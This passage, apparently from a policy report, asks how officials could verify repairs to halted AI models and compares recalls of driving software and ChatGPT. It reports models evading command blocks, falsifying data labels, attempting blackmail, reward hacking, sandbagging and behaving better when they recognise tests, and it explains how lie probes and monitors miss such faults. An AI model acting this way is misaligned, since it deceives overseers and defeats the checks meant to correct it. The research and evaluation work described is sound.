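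A repair also may not last through further training. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B gave misaligned answers 29.5 per cent of the time after they induced emergent misalignment in it. Fine-tuning on general safety examples cut this to 3.8 per cent, but it rose to 14.8 per cent after they trained the model on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. When they repaired the model with PEARL instead, the rate stayed below 2 per cent. But their main test used the eight standard questions without the Python format, so it couldn't detect the kind of hidden fault that Dubiński and colleagues found.

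Anthropic saw something similar in a model that had learned reward hacking. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard form of safety training, and found that it was still misaligned in some contexts. This result matters more than another example with a deliberately planted fault, because reward hacking can arise in ordinary training without anyone intending it.

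MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used in training its own models. During training, the developer tells the model that the bad behaviour is acceptable, for example that it may exploit the grader in a coding task. The idea is that the model learns to cheat when allowed, without becoming generally dishonest. A developer can't apply this to a finished model, but could use it when repeating the training that went wrong.

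Inoculation can leave hidden faults of its own. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model then misbehaved when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", though the original model did not. In a separate experiment, the problem was smaller when GPT-4.1 trained on answers it had written itself, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works, but this didn't help every model they tried.

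### When the model recognises the test

The models in these experiments reacted to a cue from their training data. A model may also react to signs that it is being tested, and behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how hard it is to rule this out.

OpenAI wrote some of its tests after Astra's training had ended. In one, a second AI system blocks an agent's command and tells it not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the agent runs into a warning or an access error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. These results are good evidence that the new training changed Astra's behaviour outside the training exercises, though it did not eliminate the problem.

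Apollo Research's tests found an even bigger difference. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs of the simulated research task, compared with 17 in 10,000 for Astra. But across Apollo's tests, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated in its reasoning for 41 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 28 per cent at the high setting. Apollo had only three days for its work, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment in either direction.

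Apollo's caution is reasonable, but Astra's written remarks about being tested can't easily explain such a large difference. If Astra would falsify labels as often as Sol and holds back only when it recognises a test, it would have to recognise more than 99 per cent of the tests to bring the rate down from 36 per cent to 0.17 per cent. That is possible only if it usually recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. This is harder to rule out because OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there.

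OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding work and tried to determine whether Astra misbehaved less than Sol only because it detected tests more often. Suspicion of a test appeared in Astra's transcripts for 9.6 per cent of the tasks and in Sol's for 2.8 per cent. OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such suspicion and compared the rest. The monitor still flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 57 per cent less often than Sol, similar to the 53 per cent for all the tasks.

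That comparison removes only the suspicion that a model writes down, so OpenAI puts more weight on a check of how realistic the simulation was. It showed Sol pairs of records, one from real work and one from the simulation with Astra, and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated record 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable. This is reassuring, but Astra is more capable than Sol and might notice signs that Sol misses.

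OpenAI also had another model check Astra's reasoning for what OpenAI calls oversight gaming, in which a model behaves well because it has been thinking about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI says a test in which the model reasons about its graders deserves as much suspicion as one it saw in training. The check depends on interpreting written reasoning, so it can't establish why the model behaved as it did. A more direct experiment would add or remove signs of testing while keeping the task the same, and measure whether the behaviour changes.

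A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse, because it may think its actions can't hurt anyone. In OpenAI's system card, AISI notes that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they attacked real systems outside their tasks. A high rate of evaluation awareness therefore makes a test result less reliable, but the real rate of misbehaviour could be higher or lower than the measured one.

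Awareness of being tested causes a different problem when a model was halted over a dangerous ability, because the model could pass the test by deliberately doing badly. The AI news publication Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

### Training against the test

A model can pass a test for the wrong reason even if it doesn't recognise the test. Retraining adjusts the weights until the model scores well on whatever the developer measures, and there may be several ways to score well. Suppose an agent claims to have checked its code when it hasn't, and the developer penalises it whenever a grader catches the false claim. The agent may learn to check its code or to admit that it didn't. But it may also learn to write reports too vague for the grader to fault, or to be honest only in tasks that resemble the training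 tasks. The penalties stop in every case, so the developer can't tell from the score which behaviour the agent has learned.

A held-out test, which the developer keeps out of training, can help tell them apart. New kinds of task would expose an agent that is honest only in the exercises, and a grader that checks reports against the computer's records would expose the vague ones. But the new test must differ from the training in the respect that matters. The eight standard questions used by Dubiński and colleagues weren't in the models' training either, but the models passed because the questions lacked the cue.

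Held-out tests also correct for luck when a developer tries many repairs and keeps the one with the best score. If a model gets half the questions right on a 200-question test and the developer tries 150 repairs that do nothing, the best score will still be about nine percentage points too high on average, by chance. Scoring the chosen repair on a fresh test removes that bias. But if the developer uses the fresh test to choose between repairs, luck affects the choice again, and a fair measurement requires another test.

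### Ten failures repaired by automated researchers

The strongest evidence that retraining can reduce known failures comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers had AI agents repair ten failures in open models with about two to seven billion weights. The failures included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking, seeking power and hiding uncertainty. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked the score.

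For each failure, the agents worked to improve results on three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model scores 0.6 before retraining and 0.8 afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. A method that makes large gains on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero overall, so the agents couldn't succeed by fitting the easiest test.

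The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, hidden from the agents and designed to provoke the same failure in a new setting. With prompt injection, for example, the agents worked on text prompts, and the held-out test involved an agent using tools. On all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. When the researchers had agents work on only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over.

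The researchers also used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so it was no longer a completely fair test of those methods. Their cleanest evidence comes from Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI auditor invents new situations meant to draw out the bad behaviour, because they did not use its results to choose methods in the main experiments. The selected methods still improved on the original models' behaviour for almost every failure and length of conversation, and did so again when the researchers applied them to models up to 4.7 times as large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so any blind spot it has would affect all these results.

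The repairs reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. If a government had halted a model for sycophancy, such a result would be evidence of progress, but officials would still have to decide whether the remaining failures were tolerable.

### What the repairs cost

Chen and colleagues checked each method for damage to general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method only if the retrained model's 95 per cent confidence interval lay entirely below the original's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, the intervals were so wide that a method could pass despite a drop of about 11 points. The researchers acknowledge that this check can rule out a collapse but can't show that the model is as able as before.

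Knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten reported methods, and mathematics scores did for seven. Instruction-following got worse in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. Any one of these drops could be chance. But if the repairs had no real effect and the ten comparisons were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The comparisons weren't fully independent, because some shared an original model, but a real side effect is still the most likely explanation.

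That side effect would be a concern for a model halted because it exceeded its instructions. The benchmark, IFEval, uses instructions that a program can check, and a model that does worse on those won't necessarily ignore a limit on what it may access. Still, a developer who reported only the fall in deception would leave out something the reviewer needs to know.

A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts used training data that imitated a benchmark's format. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a flagged attempt, but the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

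### From small models to halted ones

In a smaller study, Chen and colleagues tried the approach on a model much closer to those halted in 2026. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the early model's score to 65 per cent on an audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. The researchers rejected any method that made the model recognise tests more often or refuse more harmless requests. The checks on the smallest models didn't cover these two side effects.

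This result is impressive for so little data, but less convincing as evidence of a repair. Sonnet 5 chose its examples by their results on the Petri audit, so the 65 per cent comes from the same test that guided its choices. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They might not, since in the work by He and colleagues even a few thousand harmless examples brought back some of the cheating.

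A developer's ability to repair a halted model this way depends largely on whether good tests for its failure already exist. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research can produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, especially on tasks that are hard to judge. Chen and colleagues avoided much of that risk by choosing failures that researchers already knew how to measure. When a model fails in a new way, the developer may have only a few transcripts of the failure, and someone must turn them into realistic tests before anyone can measure whether a repair worked. An outside assessor could write some of those tests and withhold them from the developer until the retraining is finished.

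## Inspecting the inside of a repaired model

Nobody can yet confirm a repair by inspecting a model's weights, but researchers have had more success with its activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model runs. An inspector can compare the activations when the model lies and when it tells the truth, or before and after a repair.

### Probes, features and comparisons

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one that detects lies, researchers collect answers they know are honest or dishonest, often by instructing the model to lie. They record the activations at one layer, and training finds a multiplier for each activation so that the total is high for lies and low for honest answers. The probe then flags any new answer whose total is above a threshold, which the researchers set so that few ordinary answers exceed it.

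Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, ask the model whether it lied in its last message, then use a probe they built to read its activations at the point where it answers yes or no. The model may answer falsely to cover up a lie, but its activations may still differ from those for an honest answer.

Unlike a probe, feature analysis doesn't require researchers to choose in advance which concept to look for. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a pattern of numbers that can be present more or less strongly. Researchers guess what a feature stands for by reading the texts in which it is strongest. They test its effect by steering, which means adding the pattern to the activations or subtracting it to see whether the model's behaviour changes.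 Without that test, they can't tell whether the feature causes the behaviour or only accompanies it.

To compare a model before and after retraining, researchers run the same prompts through both versions and look for features whose strength has changed. They can also train one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both versions at once, and some of its features may belong to only one version. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests that crosscoders may be a poor way to find faults with a secret trigger, because they look for the change only indirectly. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends the method as a first step before other checks.

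### The feature behind emergent misalignment

The best-known comparison comes from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who studied why GPT-4o gave malicious answers after training on bad advice or insecure code. They ran 44 prompts through the original and retrained models and ranked 2.1 million features by how much each one's activation had increased. They then steered the original model with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled the bad behaviour most strongly.

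They called the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature, because it was strongest in passages that quoted morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed such answers. This is much better evidence about a cause than a list of plausible explanations like the one the Comet's engineers worked from.

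The feature became stronger when the model trained on bad data, before the model's behaviour changed. It was already substantially stronger when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. In the mixtures the researchers tried, misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples reached 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code. The feature was also stronger in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, though that model scored zero on the main misalignment test.

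A reviewer should therefore check both the model's answers and the strength of the feature after a repair. A model retrained on good health advice had almost stopped giving malicious answers, but it was still more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code, so the original habit had partly survived.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature made healthy models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. They also traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Training on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. A developer who has found the feature behind a failure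 may therefore not know which training data to remove.

OpenAI's experiment was also an easy case, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They already knew what the bad behaviour was and could trigger it easily, and the retraining was too brief to change much else. If a developer repairs a halted model with months of reinforcement learning, thousands of features may change for reasons unrelated to the failure.

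### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a newer tool, developed at Anthropic, that translates activations into words. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, at that point in the text and later. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J. If h stands for the activations at some point and W for the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into word scores, then:

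word scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here "norm" is a standard rescaling step. The highest-scoring words are those the model is disposed to output at some point, even if it never outputs them in this conversation.

The researchers tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test where the model reads emails that it could use to blackmail an executive. The word list included "leverage", "fake" and "fictional". They then removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" from the activations. The model wrote that it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

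A reviewer could repeat the tests of a repaired model with its activations altered in this way, to see whether its good behaviour depends on recognising a test. That would be more direct than relying on what the model writes about being tested, though the altered model isn't quite the one people will use.

The most relevant result for repairs comes from the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained to reward hack and then safety-trained. After the safety training, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in longer coding tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared near the top of the list read from its activations as it began to answer. They found almost none in a comparison model that had not been trained to reward hack. Safety training had reduced the signal but not removed it, so inspecting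 the activations revealed a problem that the chat tests had not. The signal appeared only on coding prompts, however, so an inspector who used other prompts would have found nothing in any version of the model.

The paper also examines why a repair works. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted it to ask for one. They then gave it transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one, and asked it for a progress report. The training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked it to reflect. When the researchers removed 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22. This is good evidence that the training worked by activating those concepts. It also suggests that the old tendency remained and that these concepts were suppressing it.

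An inspector would still miss a lot with this tool. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, and its output from roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable. It also doesn't show how the concepts it lists are related. In the paper's examples, "fake" appeared both when a model was inventing a bug and when a model had correctly recognised that some search results were false. Gurnee and colleagues found that models can do routine processing without these representations, so bad behaviour that has become routine might not show up. They decline to claim that monitoring the representations is enough to detect misalignment.

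### Searches for a hidden fault

The researchers in these studies knew what was wrong with the model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a fault they hadn't been told about. They trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model.

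*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the team that failed could only prompt the model, while at least one successful team had the model's weights and training data. This supports giving inspectors more access, but it doesn't show how much examining the activations helped, since a team might find the objective by reading the training data.

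Outside investigators don't always get such access. Goyal and colleagues note that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions, and couldn't query the main model involved. Inspecting a repaired model's activations would require much more access.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often particular tools help uncover a model's hidden behaviour. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 such behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times per set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which did not look inside the model. That tool had another AI system write many opening passages for the model to continue,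 and the continuations sometimes revealed what the model had learned in training.

The tools that used activations did worse. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent. On those trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by nearly four points, partly because the agent followed false leads from the tools. Sparse autoencoders helped the agent find one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, but the agent found it in 15 runs with each of two prompting tools.

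A stronger investigator would probably learn more from the same tools. In one case, the features pointed to programming tests, but the agent still failed to work out that the model was cheating on them. A reviewer of a repair has an easier task than this agent, because the halt has already revealed one failure to look for. But if the repair has introduced a new fault, the reviewer has to search for it much as the agent did, without knowing what it is.

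False alarms are a problem too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team at the UK AI Security Institute five models, two of which sandbagged, or hid their abilities during tests. After up to 160 hours of work, the team correctly identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three models that did not sandbag. Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but harmless quirks in other models also triggered them.

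When the team was allowed to train the models, training on a single worked example restored a sandbagging model's full ability. The same training also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Brief training seems to be a better test for hidden abilities than reading activations, much as relearning exposed knowledge that unlearning had not removed.

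### How often lie detectors fail

Cooney and colleagues, at the same institute, provide the clearest error rates for probes. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. To check that a denial was a lie, they looked for the belief in the model's written reasoning. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

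| Detector | When told to lie | When trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

These are median scores. A lie detector that works well on models instructed to lie can therefore be nearly useless on a model that learned to lie in training. The second kind of lying is the more likely problem in a halted model. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying.

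Published error rates can also be wrong. An earlier team reported that its probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies while flagging 1 per cent of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the team's code set the threshold, and the corrected detection rate was 73.2 per cent.

None of the 13 models had been trained to evade the detectors. If a developer rewards a model for a low score on a lie probe, the model may become more honest, or its activations may change so that the probe no longer detects its lies. Cooney and colleagues call for experiments on this. Until someone runs them, a reviewer should keep at least one probe held out, as with any other test.

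### What an official could rely on

Internal evidence is most useful now for supporting the claim that the developer has found and removed the root cause. The developer could identify a feature that is stronger in the halted model, then show that adding it to an earlier, healthy version causes the failure and that subtracting it from the halted model stops the failure. The developer could then show that the feature has returned to normal in the repaired model. The reviewer should choose some of the prompts for this last step, including some close to the original failure. These results would make a good case that the feature was involved, though the same failure could also have another cause.

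The evidence is weaker for the claim that nothing else broke, where a comparison can mainly suggest what to test next. As for whether the repair will last, a signal that persists afterward is a good reason to delay the model's return until the developer can explain the signal. Finding no signal is much weaker evidence, because the tool may have missed one.

How much less depends on the error rates. Let p be the chance, before the inspection, that the fault remains. Let m be the share of faulty models that the inspection misses and f the share of sound models that it wrongly flags. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance that the fault remains is:

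p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

Suppose an official thinks the fault is equally likely to be gone or still there. If an inspection of the whole model were as accurate as the corrected probe was on single answers, with m at 26.8 per cent and f at 1 per cent, a clear result would reduce the chance that the fault remains from 50 to 21 per cent. That reduction is useful, but 21 per cent is far too high for a model that was halted because it helped people build weapons. With a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and the same rate of false alarms, the inspection would miss 69 per cent of faults, and a clear result would reduce the chance only to 41 per cent.

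Cooney and colleagues give 95 per cent as an example of the confidence a safety argument might need. If there is an even chance that the repaired model is still faulty, an inspection can provide that confidence only if it misses no more than about 5 per cent of faulty models. For 99 per cent confidence, it can miss only 1 per cent. If other evidence has already reduced the chance of a remaining fault to 10 per cent, an inspection that misses 9 per cent of faulty models is enough for 99 per cent confidence.

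Somebody would also have to measure those rates. By the rule of three, an inspection would have to catch the fault in all of about 60 faulty models to show that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of faults, and in all of about 300 to show that it misses fewer than 1 per cent. The faults would need to resemble the one that caused the halt. AuditBench has 56 models, all with planted faults, and its best tool missed the fault in 42 per cent of runs.

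## What happened after fixes to driving software and chatbots in use

Once a repaired system is back in use, it receives inputs that no tester thought of, and how it handles them is further evidence about the repair. Driving software has some of the best public records of this, because regulators collect reports of crashes and traffic violations, and companies often repair the software while the cars stay on the road. Chatbot use is recorded too, but outsiders see much less of those records.

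### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Every state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove past while children could still have been crossing.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Waymo attributed the problem to a software update. The software already had a working feature to keep cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo, a release dated 20 August made a general improvement to how the software predicted what other road users would do, but caused this feature to malfunction. A car waiting for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on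 to clear the way.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. The company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed a formal recall on 10 December. It told NHTSA that it had validated the fix before installing it, but didn't describe the tests.

Reports from Austin, Texas, soon cast doubt on the repair. The city's school buses carry cameras, and the district reports violations to the police, so its count doesn't depend on Waymo. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about the software. Some of those five may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the correction. But CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports a twentieth citation after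 Waymo said it had fixed the problem. By mid-January the total was 24 according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026), or 23 according to Education Week (2026).

By the higher count, Austin recorded 14 violations before Waymo's letter and ten in the ten weeks after it, a period that included the Christmas holidays. If the correction had removed the failure, one would not expect ten more violations. Waymo had even tested its software on the district's buses in December.

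NHTSA said Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025. At that rate, the fleet covered roughly 17 million miles between the end of the roll-out and the middle of January. Most of those miles involved no school bus, so the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped bus would be more useful. Neither Waymo's report nor the district's counts include it.

Waymo's own count was also lower than the cities' count. Its December report lists 12 citations that it had linked to the fault, the last on 14 November, while Austin and Atlanta together knew of 26 cases by 5 December. Some of the 26 may not have led to a citation, and others may have had a different cause.

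One later case had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB account, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The software sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Waymo may have fully corrected the original error, but the correction covered only one of the ways a car could pass a bus, and tests of the driving software alone would have missed this one.

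Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the failure isn't unique to Waymo. The bus cameras film everyone, so someone could use the footage to compare how often Waymo cars and human drivers fail to stop. Waymo's safety board looked at figures for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give them.

NHTSA announced on 9 November 2026 that it was investigating whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA also wants to "identify the causes" of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since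 March.

Luck is unlikely to explain those clean months. The 12 citations in Waymo's report came within about seven weeks. At that rate, ten weeks of school would bring about 17 more, and if citations are independent, the chance of seeing none is far below one in a million. Better software is the obvious explanation, but the cars may also have met fewer buses, since the schools were closed for the summer and both districts had asked Waymo to stay off the roads when pupils were travelling. And if Waymo kept improving the software, the clean months are evidence that the later versions worked, not that the correction it installed in November 2025 did.

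### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that matches the car's speed to traffic. Unlike a Waymo taxi, it needs a driver who watches the road, and NHTSA suspected that it did too little to keep drivers watching. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes. The agency set aside 489 for reasons such as missing data, another driver's fault or Autopilot not being in use. Among the other 467, foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes.

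In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them new software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes. On two models, Tesla made the warnings larger and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. The software monitored drivers more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic controls away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also gave drivers the option to switch the system on with one pull of the control instead of two. With this setting, accidentally overriding the steering also cancels the cruise control, and the car slows enough for the driver to notice.

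NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened another, into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. They fall into the same three groups as the earlier crashes:

| Kind of crash | Before the recall | With the new software |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
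| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver cancelled the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The mix of the three kinds of crash hardly changed, which suggests the recall didn't eliminate any of them. This doesn't show whether crashes became rarer, because an update that halved all three kinds would have left the mix the same. Twenty crashes in four and a half months would be an improvement if 60 were expected at the old rate, but not if 20 were. Because of chance variation, a count of 20 is also consistent with a long-run average of anywhere between 12 and 31 crashes over the same period, so it would be hard to distinguish an update that prevented a quarter of crashes from one that had no effect.

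To calculate a rate, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each week with Autopilot on under the new software, with Autopilot on under the old software, and with Autopilot off. With these figures, NHTSA could compare the old and new software over the same weeks, when both groups of cars faced much the same weather and traffic. Owners who install updates promptly may be more careful drivers, though, which could skew the comparison. Anyone checking a repaired AI model could usefully request similar data.

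Crashes are harder to count than miles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that Tesla does not learn of every crash, because its cars mostly send crash data when an airbag or similar device has fired, which happens in only a minority of the crashes police record. If a repair made severe crashes milder, some would disappear from Tesla's data. The reduced severity would be a real benefit, but the count would exaggerate how many crashes the repair had prevented.

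NHTSA found weaknesses in the recall without having to wait for more crashes. Its engineers covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The single-pull setting, an important part of the remedy, was off by default in cars that Tesla had already sold, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving.

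The remedy also kept changing. After the recall, Tesla adjusted the sensitivity of its stricter monitoring. It also released updates outside the recall that were meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes. NHTSA asked why these weren't part of the recall, and how large a reduction in crashes Tesla had expected and observed from each update. Without such figures, a fall in crashes couldn't be traced to a particular change.

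By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a garage visit could match that rate. But the figure only counts installations and doesn't show whether the new software prevented any crashes.

The end of an investigation also doesn't prove that a repair worked. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an inquiry into a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone, after Tesla had updated the software. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the inquiry covered nearly 2.6 million cars and about 100 crashes, none of which caused injuries. The agency said it closed the inquiry because the crashes mostly happened at low speed and did minor damage. It could reasonably have done so even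 if the updates had made little difference.

### Cruise's suspension in California

Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, lost its permission to operate in California partly because it didn't tell the regulator everything one of its cars had done in a crash. On 2 October 2023, the car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had just struck. It stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles concluded in its order that this manoeuvre increased the risk of further injury. It also found that Cruise hadn't disclosed the manoeuvre when the two met the next day.

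The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service on 24 October. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) sets no end date. The department gave Cruise a form to apply for its permit back, California DMV's *Request for Reinstatement* (2023). KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* quotes the department as saying it would approve nothing until Cruise met the requirements "to the department's satisfaction". The state's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services, also suspended Cruise's permit.

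Such a standard lets the DMV ask for whatever evidence the case turns out to need. It also prevents anyone outside the department from knowing in advance which test result would be good enough, or checking afterwards whether Cruise met the standard.

Cruise had two failures to repair. In November 2023 it changed its software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision of this kind. It had also failed to tell the DMV what had happened, which no software update could fix. The DMV noted in its order that the omission made it harder to evaluate whether Cruise's cars were safe. Since Cruise held most of the records, the DMV would have had reason to doubt the evidence for a repair as well, unless it could check the records itself.

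The new software never built up a record with passengers in California because General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, before Cruise resumed the service there.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT for most users. The update made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also encouraged anger and impulsive actions, and that this could be dangerous for people with mental health problems. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

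The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the test results and the users who liked the model.

The A/B tests had both real users and a proper comparison group, which most records of use lack, but their results were still misleading. People tend to like being flattered, so a test that measures whether users like a model can favour flattery even when it makes the model worse for them. OpenAI had made the same mistake in training when it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this weakened the signals that had been holding sycophancy in check.

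Wider use exposed the problem within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, a scale no test team can match, and many of them posted examples in public. However, users were exposed to the fault while they were finding it, which may be acceptable for flattery but wouldn't be for help with weapons.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including sycophancy, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some versions before release. These changes address the gap in its testing. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025), who had criticised OpenAI's first statement as thin, compares its later explanation to a good report on a service outage. The comparison is fair because the longer account shows outsiders which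 test was missing, and so what to ask about the next update.

### The blocks on Grok

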